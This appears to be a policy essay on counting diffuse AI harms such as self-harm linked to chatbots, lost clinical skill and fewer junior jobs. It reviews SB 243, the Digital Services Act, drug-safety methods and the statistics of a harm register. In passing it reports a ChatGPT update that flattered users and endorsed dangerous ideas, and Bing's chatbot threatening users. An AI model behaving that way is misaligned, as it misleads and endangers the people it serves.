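California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, is the only one of these laws that requires a published count connected with suicide. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It excludes customer-service bots and some other tools. Companies that run companion chatbots must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year, and the office must post the data on its website.

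The number of referrals measures how often the company's safeguard operated, not how many people were harmed, so it can rise when a chatbot becomes safer. Suppose users express suicidal thoughts in 10,000 conversations every year. If the software recognises half of these conversations in the first year and 80 per cent in the second, the published figure rises from 5,000 to 8,000, although users are no more distressed and more of them have seen a helpline number. Likewise, if two companies have the same number of these conversations, the one with poorer detection will report fewer referrals.

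The law also limits the report to the number of notices and a description of the company's procedures. This protects users' privacy, but it leaves out how many people use the chatbot each year, how many received at least one notice, and what happened to them. Adding the first two numbers would let readers compare companies without identifying any users.

Companies must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law does not require them all to use the same one. It is also uncertain which general chatbots count as companions. ChatGPT, for example, can hold a friendly conversation over many days, but many people use it only for work.

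### Large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act deals more directly with harm added up across a population. Its rules on systemic risk apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year these companies must assess the systemic risks their services create, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and take steps to reduce them. An independent auditor checks their compliance. The companies publish the assessments and audits, though they can remove confidential material, and they publish their number of EU users every six months.

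This makes the Act the only one of these general laws to combine a broad duty to look for harm with a public denominator. However, it does not specify what a platform must count, so a company can describe a risk to teenagers' mental health, list its safeguards and publish the result without estimating how many teenagers were affected.

Article 40 of the Act offers a way round this. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data if they work for a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the result and can keep the data secure. Detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. A researcher could ask how many people in each region saw AI-written answers to searches about self-harm, then compare the regions' hospital admissions before and after the platform changed those answers. The platform can ask the regulator to amend the request if sharing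 the data would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, so access may be slow. Researchers must also explain which systemic risk they are studying, so someone has to suspect the harm in advance.

The Digital Services Act covers chatbots built into designated services, such as the AI answers in Google Search and the chatbot Grok on X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. The July amendment to the AI Act put the AI Office in charge of AI systems that are part of designated platforms, and made the Digital Services Act's risk assessments the starting point for examining them. Part of the stated justification was the platforms' "potential to cause complex and large societal harms".

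Stand-alone chatbots are less certain to be covered. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. But the duties begin only four months after the Commission designates a service, and in early 2026 it was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. A designation limited to search might leave out the long private conversations that worry clinicians most.

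### The three test harms

The table shows how the three examples would fare under each set of rules.

| | Published? | Usage figures required? | Loss of doctors' skill | 1,000 extra cases of self-harm | Fewer junior jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | No | No report | No report | No report |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No | No | No report | Only cases linked to the model | No report |
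| EU medical-device rules | Mostly no | Yes | Probably no report | No report | No report |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Not individual reports | No | No report | No report | No report |
| SB 243 | Yes | No | No report | A count of referrals, not of harm | No report |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, with redactions | Yes | No report | Possibly, if the law covers the chatbot | No report |

None of these laws captures the fall in hiring. An employer that needs fewer juniors because its AI works well has no malfunction to report, and the graduates it does not hire have no right to a job. If hiring software rejected women more often than men, Article 73 could eventually apply, since discrimination breaches a fundamental right. Under the Digital Services Act, a researcher could ask LinkedIn, a designated platform, for data on advertisements for junior posts, but employment is not among the systemic risks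 the law lists. New York's layoff notices would not show the fall because nobody was laid off.

The laws also make AI companies responsible for most of the reporting, though these companies seldom have the evidence. OpenAI does not know how many graduates an accountancy firm used to hire, and the makers of polyp-detection software do not see colonoscopies that doctors perform without it. Hospitals and employers know what has changed, but these laws do not require them to report it. Even for self-harm, where a company has the conversations, the injuries appear in hospital records.

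### Lessons from drug safety

Drug regulators have relied on incident reports for more than sixty years. They started because of thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and in Britain in 1958. Many women took it for morning sickness, and it injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide, many of them born with shortened or missing limbs. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia linked the injuries to the drug, and it came off the market in Germany and Britain by the end of the year. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, asking doctors to send in a yellow form whenever they suspected that a medicine had harmed a patient.

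Doctors could identify thalidomide as the cause from a handful of cases because the injuries were rare and distinctive. Reports work much less well when a drug makes a common condition more common. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx until 2004, increased the risk of heart attacks. Graham and colleagues (2005, *The Lancet*) studied 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan and estimated that the drug had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient had a heart attack had no particular reason to blame the painkiller. The extra cases of self-harm in the example would be just as hard to recognise.

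Most suspected reactions also go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94 per cent went unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 per cent. At 82 per cent, 100 reports would represent about 560 reactions, and at 98 per cent, 5,000. Multiplying reports by an average correction would therefore give an unreliable total. Doctors also failed to report most serious reactions, with a median of 95 per cent unreported in hospital studies.

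These doctors had a reporting form, some training in side effects and a prescription showing what the patient had taken. Someone harmed by a chatbot's advice usually has none of these, so harms from AI are unlikely to be reported at a higher rate than drug side effects.

Publicity can instead increase the number of reports. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed the tablets' inactive ingredients in New Zealand. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) describes how the authorities received 14 reports of side effects in the 30 years before the change and more than 1,400 in the 18 months after it, as newspapers and television covered patients' complaints. The yearly rate rose about 2,000-fold, although tests found that the active ingredient was the same. Some patients may have had real trouble adjusting to the new tablets, but the number of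 reports mostly followed the news coverage.

Regulators partly make up for missing denominators by comparing reports with one another:

proportional reporting ratio = share of one drug's reports that mention a reaction ÷ share of all other drugs' reports that mention it

The same method could work for chatbots. Suppose 30 of 300 reports about one chatbot mention self-harm, compared with 200 of 10,000 reports about the others. The ratio is 10 per cent ÷ 2 per cent, or 5. Drug regulators often treat a ratio of at least 2, with three or more cases, as a reason to look further. But a famous lawsuit could raise the ratio by prompting similar reports about the same company. The method also compares each chatbot only with the others, so if they all caused self-harm equally often, the ratio would be close to 1 however many people they hurt.

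Regulators therefore added systems that do not depend on someone suspecting a drug caused harm. Britain began building a research database from family doctors' records in 1987. In 2007 the US Congress told the Food and Drug Administration to develop a system that could draw on the records of 100 million patients by 2012. This became Sentinel. With such data, researchers can count heart attacks among people who took a drug and among similar people who did not. Regulators still collect incident reports because these are cheap and good at revealing rare reactions.

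AI researchers cannot yet use linked health records in this way. These records work for drugs because the prescription records the exposure, but when the Danish researchers searched psychiatric notes for mentions of chatbots, they found none in most notes. A reporting law could require companies to supply part of the missing information, but none of the laws in the table requires data that researchers could link to health records.

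### The case against wider duties

Wider reporting would cost money and might produce little of value. When the EU postponed its high-risk rules, it said that late standards and unprepared national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. American companies face different rules in each state, so a small firm might have to hire a lawyer to find out which form to use. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the New York law as in tension with federal efforts to replace these differing state rules.

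Irrelevant reports could also overwhelm officials. If OpenAI had to report every user who showed signs of suicidal planning, it would file about 1.2 million reports a week, based on its estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show such signs. If each reader handled 50 reports a day, five days a week, the regulator would need 4,800 readers for this one company. Most of the reports would concern people whom the chatbot had not harmed.

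This is a good argument against reporting every case, but not against reporting totals. Companies already calculate weekly users and the share of conversations their software flags, so sending a regulator a few such figures every month would cost relatively little. Self-driving car companies in California now have to report their mileage, and large platforms in the EU publish their user numbers.

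But harm can stay hidden if only the regulator sees the totals. For about twenty years the US Food and Drug Administration let some makers of medical devices send summaries of known problems instead of individual public reports. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while almost 10,000 had gone into a database that doctors could not see. The programme had saved paperwork, but it had also made a common problem look rare to the surgeons using the staplers. After the story, the agency ended the programme and released the old data.

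Companies object to publication because usage figures can help competitors and conversations are private. The privacy concern is serious for individual cases, and even a total can identify someone if it covers only one village in one week. National totals carry much less risk. Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection, since OpenAI already voluntarily announces its number of weekly users. More detailed figures, such as use by age or region, could be valuable to a rival, but a regulator could share them with approved researchers without publishing them, as the Digital Services Act allows.

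The hardest objection is that legal liability gives companies a reason not to investigate. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) warns of fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover under the AI Act, and of possible civil claims. A company that studies its users carefully may produce evidence for a lawsuit against it. The duty to report under Article 73 depends on the company learning of an incident, so a competitor that never looks has nothing to disclose.

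The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this principle will hold in practice. Aviation offers stronger protection. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could stop claimants from using a company's submission of statistics as proof of fault, while still letting injured people demand the records of their own conversations. The rule would have to cover only companies that reported on time, because otherwise it would equally protect companies that never looked for harm.

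## What a register of diffuse AI harms would need

Past and present attempts to count harm suggest what a register of diffuse AI harms would need. The table compares six of them.

| | Numerator | Denominator | Baseline | Who reports | Known bias | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in Victorian England | Deaths, by age and cause | Census population | Farr's healthy districts | Relatives, doctors and registrars | Doubtful causes, unregistered infants | The General Board of Health, above 23 deaths per 1,000 |
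| Self-driving cars | Crashes | Miles driven | Human drivers' crash rate | Car companies | Many human crashes go unreported | State and federal regulators |
| Chatbots and mental health | Flagged conversations, or patients whose notes mention a chatbot | Users, or all patients | None | AI companies, clinic staff | Software errors, questions staff do not ask | Mostly the companies |
| Entry-level jobs | Young people's jobs in exposed occupations | The same jobs in November 2022 | Change in less exposed occupations | Employers, through payroll records | Mostly larger firms, changes in education | Nobody in particular |
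| Doctors' skill | Colonoscopies that find an adenoma | All colonoscopies | Detection before the software arrived | Doctors, in routine reports | A change in which patients came | Hospitals |
| Scientific writing | Abstracts with words AI favours | All abstracts | Trend before ChatGPT | Nobody, since researchers count published text | People pick up the same words | Journals |

The most useful of these counts came from records kept whether or not anyone suspected a cause. The Danish psychiatric notes mentioned chatbots only by chance, so they could not give a rate of harm. Even good figures did not guarantee action. The first row is the only case where a published rate gave anyone the power to step in, and the General Board, which held that power, seldom used it.

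Deaths are easier to count than most AI harms. Farr and Chadwick could argue about whether a labourer had died of hunger or fever, but the death itself was not in doubt. The clinicians who rated chatbot replies for OpenAI, by contrast, disagreed roughly a quarter of the time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also treats as unsolved the question of whether one model harming many people is one incident or many. A register of diffuse harms can avoid this question by counting people, so it would record 200 late cases of appendicitis as 200 patients, regardless of the number of incidents.

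Farr could also compare the towns with healthy districts. Few places are free enough of AI to serve as a comparison, and AI systems change much faster than Victorian sewers did. Parikh and colleagues point out that a single model update can change what millions of people encounter, wherever they live.

### Definitions that survive a change

A register should publish its case definitions before anyone sees the figures, because afterwards each side will prefer the definition that suits it. Each definition should describe something a nurse or payroll clerk can recognise without having an opinion about AI, such as hospital treatment for a self-inflicted injury. A suspicion that a chatbot contributed belongs in a separate field, like the second of Rumsey's two forms.

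Definitions will still have to change. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, suggests labeling every record with the version of the rules in force. When a category splits, the register records the old category as the parent of both new ones. If "self-harm" is split into 600 injuries and 400 poisonings, anyone can add the two counts and continue the old series at 1,000.

This works when a category is split, but not when it is broadened. When hospitals start asking every teenager about suicidal thoughts, adding up the new categories will not recover the old total. The register would have to apply both the old and new rules to the same patients for a few months and publish the difference. Otherwise, it would repeat the confusion over hospital visits in New Jersey.

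Tempest-Walters's main proposal is a standard record for every occasion when a professional consults an AI system. Its eight fields cover the task, the AI's recommendation, its reasons, how serious a mistake would be, two scores for the quality of the advice, whether the professional contested it, and what they used instead. One score measures how well the advice agrees with the institution's policy, and the other how well evidence supports it. For example, if a bank's software recommends refusing a mortgage because of the applicant's short employment history, the recommendation might follow the bank's policy but rest on weak evidence.

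The record covers routine consultations as well as failures, so a hospital could use it to calculate rates. For example, it could see what share of the software's advice on a particular condition its doctors rejected, and whether that share was changing.

A second AI system would assign the scores, and they may not be meaningful. In a small test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57 treatment plans for 19 invented rheumatology patients twice. Its scores were fairly repeatable, with the same policy score both times for 84 per cent of the plans and the same evidence score for 81 per cent. But it rated the specialists' plans slightly below GPT-4's on evidence, apparently because the specialists gave brief reasons and used treatments whose support lay outside the guideline. The scores measured agreement with a document rather than whether a patient would do well.

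The method also needs an agreed policy, a body of evidence and a professional who is accountable for the decision. It could work in hospitals and banks, but not in a teenager's conversations with a chatbot.

For chatbots, a better model is the history of cholesterol testing, which Tempest-Walters also describes. Early tests were too inaccurate for researchers to compare populations. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public-health agency, then established a common reference method across more than 500 laboratories. A register could similarly give every chatbot company the same test material, which clinicians had already rated, and measure how well each company's software detected signs of suicidal planning. It could then correct the published figures:

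true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the earlier invented example, the software caught 80 per cent of users who were planning suicide and wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 others, so it flagged 0.15 per cent of all users. The formula gives (0.0015 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.8 − 0.0007), which is the true share of 0.1 per cent. If engineers halved the false alarms, the flagged share would fall while the corrected share stayed the same. The test set would have to be large, because 10,000 users who were not planning suicide would produce only about seven false alarms.

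### Measuring personal and ambient exposure

Personal exposure is a person's own use of AI, and companies hold most records of it. Each month they could report how many people in each age group and region used a system, how heavily they used it, and for what purpose. They could also report when they changed their models.

A count of weekly users would not distinguish someone who asks for a recipe once a week from someone who confides in a chatbot for three hours every night. Parikh and colleagues propose recording which systems a person has access to, which they use, how often and why, and how much they depend on them.

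Without such figures, even a quick warning is hard to interpret. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update about a week after releasing it, when users complained online that it flattered them and endorsed dangerous ideas. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that this fault was unusually easy to turn into a popular post. They also cite a study of a ChatGPT forum where posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Researchers could have spotted this growth almost as it happened, but they could not have known how common such use was.

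Surveys can fill some of the gaps in company records. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that people use chatbots to diagnose themselves and to learn more about lab results, among other reasons. Nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. But harmful information can also seem helpful at the time, such as when a chatbot wrongly reassures a patient about a stomach ache.

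Questions about AI therefore belong in surveys that also record people's health or employment. Parikh and colleagues think existing surveys could add them at modest cost. But people misjudge their own digital habits, so researchers would need to check some answers against phone records. Analysts would also need to compare people with similar education. In the survey Parikh and colleagues used, 73 per cent of adults without a high-school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 per cent of graduates. Graduates tend to be healthier anyway, so a simple comparison could make AI seem to improve people's health.

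The register would need different sources for ambient exposure, which comes from other people's use of AI. A patient answering a survey cannot say whether their insurer used software to judge their claim, and the software's maker may not know what happened to the patient. Insurers, hospitals and large employers would have to report when they adopted a system, when they changed it, and how many decisions they made with it. Researchers could then compare institutions that adopted the same software at different times.

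Companies could create a similar comparison by releasing major updates to randomly chosen regions a few weeks apart. The American health service for veterans did something like this when it gave polyp-detection software to randomly chosen sites. The comparison would be weaker for chatbots, because people in one region talk to people in another and read what they post. It would still be better than updating everyone's chatbot on the same day and guessing what would have happened otherwise.

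### Keeping the old series going

New questions are of limited use if the older ones disappear. The Polish colonoscopy study had only about three months of earlier data, and economists still argue about when the decline in entry-level jobs began. A register should list the health, employment and education records that serve as its baselines, and the owners of those records should have to give notice before changing or ending them.

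The CDC's National Health Interview Survey shows how vulnerable such records are. ABC News' *Americans with disabilities worry about proposed changes to major national health survey* (2026) reports that the federal government plans to shrink the survey dramatically. Disabled Americans fear that a smaller survey would undercount them. Cutting a sample to a quarter of its size doubles the margin of error, and the loss of precision is worst for small groups, such as teenagers who use a companion chatbot every day.

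CDC's *2028 NHIS Questionnaire Redesign* (2026) describes a separate plan to modernise how the survey collects data. The redesign would be a convenient time to add questions about AI. However, rewording existing questions about depression or sleep could change how people answer them, making the results hard to compare with the earlier baseline. The agency should therefore use both the old and new versions of the questions during the changeover.

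AI can alter the records that researchers would use to measure its effects. Parikh and colleagues note that where many people die outside the health system, algorithms already assign causes of death. A new version of such an algorithm could make deaths from one disease seem to rise and deaths from another seem to fall. Keeping the original description of each death would let researchers run both versions on the same cases.

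### An independent office and regular audits

An office that publishes these figures will need protection from people with an interest in them. Chadwick ran the Poor Law system when he objected to Farr's figures for deaths from starvation. A ministry responsible for attracting AI investment, or an industry body, would have a similar conflict of interest. The office should therefore report to the legislature, with a budget for several years and the right to publish without a minister's approval. Farr was also a campaigner, so the office should publish the data behind its conclusions and leave decisions about restrictions to someone else.

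*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) says civil society, which includes charities and academics, does most of the monitoring of AI after its release, with limited capacity and little access to companies' information. People still take its statements seriously. Abraham and colleagues recall that a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". A public office with a fixed procedure for such announcements would help readers tell a measured rate from an editor's impression.

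The office would also need to estimate how much it was missing. One method is to compare two separate lists of the same events:

estimated total = cases on the first list × cases on the second list ÷ cases on both

Suppose hospitals identify 400 people whom a chatbot may have harmed, a survey team identifies 300, and 60 people are on both lists. The estimated total is 400 × 300 ÷ 60, or 2,000 people, so the hospitals found about a fifth of them. This method assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. If both lists mostly contain the worst cases, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

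Companies' monitoring software also needs audits. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the faults. They conclude that where effects are diffuse, companies may be unable to detect an incident and will depend entirely on reports from the people affected. Relying on those reports would miss a harm like the late appendicitis, which the patients cannot recognise either. Mengesha and colleagues argue more convincingly that harms too diffuse or private for people to report require surveys and data from providers.

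An audit should sometimes report that the answer is unknown. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Publishing "unknown" would prevent readers from mistaking missing data for safety, and would show which records to improve next.

### How many people it takes to detect a 10 per cent rise

Suppose a register knows how many events to expect without AI and wants to detect a rise of 10 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a rise that is real. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5 per cent test with 80 per cent power. Chance moves a count by about its square root, which leads to this approximation:

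expected events needed = ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ proportional rise)²

The 1.645 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.842 from the required power. Detecting a 10 per cent rise (0.1) requires about 620 expected events. Chance moves a count of that size by about 25, so the register would raise the alarm above 661. A real 10 per cent rise would bring the average count to 682, and the count would then exceed 661 about four times in five.

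Suicide is rare, so meeting this standard would take a large population. At 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, close to the American rate, 620 deaths correspond to about 4.4 million person-years, which could be 4.4 million people followed for a year or 53 million for a month. If a company replaces its model every month, a version with fewer than 53 million users will be replaced before its effect on suicide could meet the standard. More common outcomes need far fewer people. At 200 cases per 100,000 people a year, the invented rate of hospital treatment for self-harm used earlier, about 310,000 person-years would be enough.

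These figures assume that the register knows who uses the chatbot. If it has only a total for the whole population, non-users dilute the effect:

| Share of people who use the chatbot | Rise in the total | Expected events needed | Person-years needed at 14 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 620 | 4.4 million |
| 50% | 5% | 2,500 | 18 million |
| 20% | 2% | 15,500 | 110 million |
| 10% | 1% | 62,000 | 440 million |

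If the register can't identify who uses the chatbot, halving the share of users quadruples the number of events needed. With one person in ten using it, the register would need more than a year of deaths from the entire United States. If it could identify the users, it would need only 4.4 million person-years of their records. Keeping records of AI use separate from health records, which Parikh and colleagues criticize, therefore also reduces statistical power.

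A longer baseline helps too. The figure of 620 applies only if the expected number is known exactly. If that number is estimated from a single earlier year with the same number of people, chance affects both years and the register needs about 1,240 expected events in each. With five earlier years, it needs about 740 a year, provided the underlying rate was steady.

If a suicide rate typically moves by 3 per cent a year for reasons unrelated to AI, a rise must be at least about 7.5 per cent to meet the same standard, however many people the register covers. A national total would therefore almost certainly not reveal the rises of 1 and 2 per cent in the table. To detect them, the register would have to compare heavy users, light users and non-users of AI in the same year, adjusting for how distressed they were to begin with.

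### A trigger that leads somewhere

The 1848 Act allowed the General Board to do nothing when the Act's trigger was met. A trigger for AI harm should make the first step mandatory. If harm passed a published level, the office would have to investigate, and a named regulator would have to announce within a fixed period what it would do and why.

The American reporting system for vaccine side effects works partly this way. Dai and colleagues describe how an unusually high number of reports, compared with a baseline, leads to further research and public notice. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, was noticed this way after Covid-19 vaccination. Dai and colleagues recommend that anyone collecting reports about an AI system likewise link particular patterns in the reports to particular actions.

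Abraham and colleagues would leave the judgement to experts instead of relying on counts alone. But a panel that meets only when it chooses could ignore an inconvenient rise in the count. It would be safer to require the panel to meet when the count rises, decide whether the rise is real, and publish its reasoning.

The significance level also has to allow for the number of tests. If the office checks 50 harms every month at the 5 per cent level, it will get about 30 false alarms a year if nothing changes. A level that allows one false alarm in 1,000 tests would reduce that to fewer than one a year, but detecting a 10 per cent rise would take about 1,550 expected events instead of 620. The office could use the looser level to decide what to examine and the stricter one to decide what requires a public response.

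Someone must also be able to act on what the register shows. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* notes that incident reporting in healthcare works best when paired with standard corrective actions. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues found that their measure of risk fell significantly after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but not after later international declarations and laws. The fall is weak evidence because so few deepfake incidents were on record in 2020. Still, it makes sense to direct a trigger at companies that can remove a video or withdraw a model, and to identify those companies beforehand.

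### Privacy

Linking chatbot use to hospital records would create a very sensitive database. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names or combining records does not always stop attackers from identifying people. A list of people who discussed suicide with a chatbot could do serious damage if it leaked.

Asking everyone for consent would respect their wishes but could bias the figures, since people in distress may be more likely to refuse. Schmit and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance*, argue that public-health ethics suits such conflicts better than rules designed for a doctor and a single patient. They cite 2017 World Health Organization guidance, whose principles are the common good, fairness, respect for persons and good governance. These principles rule out collecting data that nobody intends to use, but leave open how much privacy to give up.

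The detection arithmetic can help limit how many users the register covers. In the invented example of a chatbot with 10 million users, hospital treatment for self-harm rose by 5 per cent, from 20,000 cases a year to 21,000. Detecting that rise takes about 2,500 expected cases, which would come from 1.2 million users in a year. The office could therefore sample one user in eight at random and leave out the rest.

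The register would not need anyone's conversations. An AI company could send a secure centre the dates and amount of each sampled person's use. The centre could match these to hospital records, delete the names and release only totals. If the public will not accept this, the register could use regional totals instead, but it would have to cover far more people to detect the same harm.

### Capture and gaming

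A register that depends on companies for its denominators gives them influence over its results. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that organisations submit to American regulators, discusses "information capture", in which regulated companies use the volume and complexity of their information to gain control over decisions. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, write that companies can also withhold information that embarrasses them. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.

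A company could also make its rate of harm look lower by exaggerating its number of users. If a chatbot harms 1,000 people and has 10 million users, the rate is 1 in 10,000, but if the company reports 12.5 million users, the rate appears to be a fifth lower. The office can check the reported number against an independent estimate from a population survey. Data on outcomes should come from hospitals, employers and statistical agencies, so that no company controls both the number of harms and the number of users.

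If the office tested each model version separately, a company could avoid the trigger by replacing its model so often that no version built up enough data, so the office should also add up results across all versions of a product. Publishing surgeons' death rates led some surgeons to avoid high-risk patients, and a company might similarly turn away vulnerable users. Its measured rate of harm would fall even if the people it refused were worse off, so the register should keep following people who stop using a product.

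Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* for an AI reporting system like those in healthcare and transport, because many risks appear only after a model is released. Such reports would give the office another check on the companies. A cluster of complaints from one hospital could reveal a harm the register had not defined, although the number of complaints could not show how common that harm was.

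### Acting before the figures are in

Building a register could become an excuse for doing nothing until it is finished. This concern is part of a wider dispute about "evidence-based AI policy". In a 2024 article, the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. They also wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that of existing technology.

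There are good reasons for this caution. A government that restricted chatbots because of a few terrible cases might take help away from people like the 32 Danish patients whose notes described constructive use. It might also blame AI for changes that had already begun, possibly including some of the decline in entry-level jobs. A register that subtracts a baseline measures something close to marginal risk.

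Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence gives more weight to harms that are easy to measure and benefits companies that control the data. They compare the demand for more proof to the tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, and quote S. J. Green, a former research head at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". They also report that five of the original article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views. These ties are a reason to examine the article's argument closely, but they do not show that it is wrong.

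The reply's most useful distinction is between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to document risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, since a government that knows too little should require more information. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the European Union required developers to report on the uses and effects of their systems after release.

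The two sides are closer than their dispute suggests, and both could support a register. By July 2025, Bommasani and his co-authors were urging governments to speed up the production of evidence through more public disclosure, monitoring after release and protection for independent researchers. They too warned that industries had used incomplete evidence to delay regulation. The two sides differ more over how much proof a government needs before it restricts a product.

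Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork negligible. That is fair for a few monthly totals, but not for a duty to report every case. If companies do not collect the totals at the time, nobody can reconstruct them later.

The evidence required for a restriction should depend on how burdensome the restriction is and how easily it can be reversed. In the invented self-harm example, the chatbot causes 1,000 extra cases a year, or about 83 a month. If early figures suggest a 40 per cent chance that the effect is real, each month of waiting leads to an expected 33 or so extra cases. That could justify returning to the previous model for a month while researchers investigate, as long as the older model is not worse in other ways. It would not by itself justify a permanent ban, which would also remove whatever help the chatbot gives.

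Action also does not have to wait until scientists know how a harm happens. Tempest-Walters recalls that Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and that the US Surgeon General's report followed in 1964, decades before anyone understood the molecular mechanism. The statistical link was enough to act on, but the report still took fourteen years to appear.

Some harms happen too suddenly for a register to detect them in advance. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, so its record gave no warning. Safety tests before release have to deal with disasters of that kind. For slower harms, the law that creates the register could set a deadline for the regulator to decide what to do with the evidence it has. If the evidence were still inconclusive, the regulator would have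 to explain publicly why it was restricting the product, leaving it alone or waiting longer, and set a new deadline.
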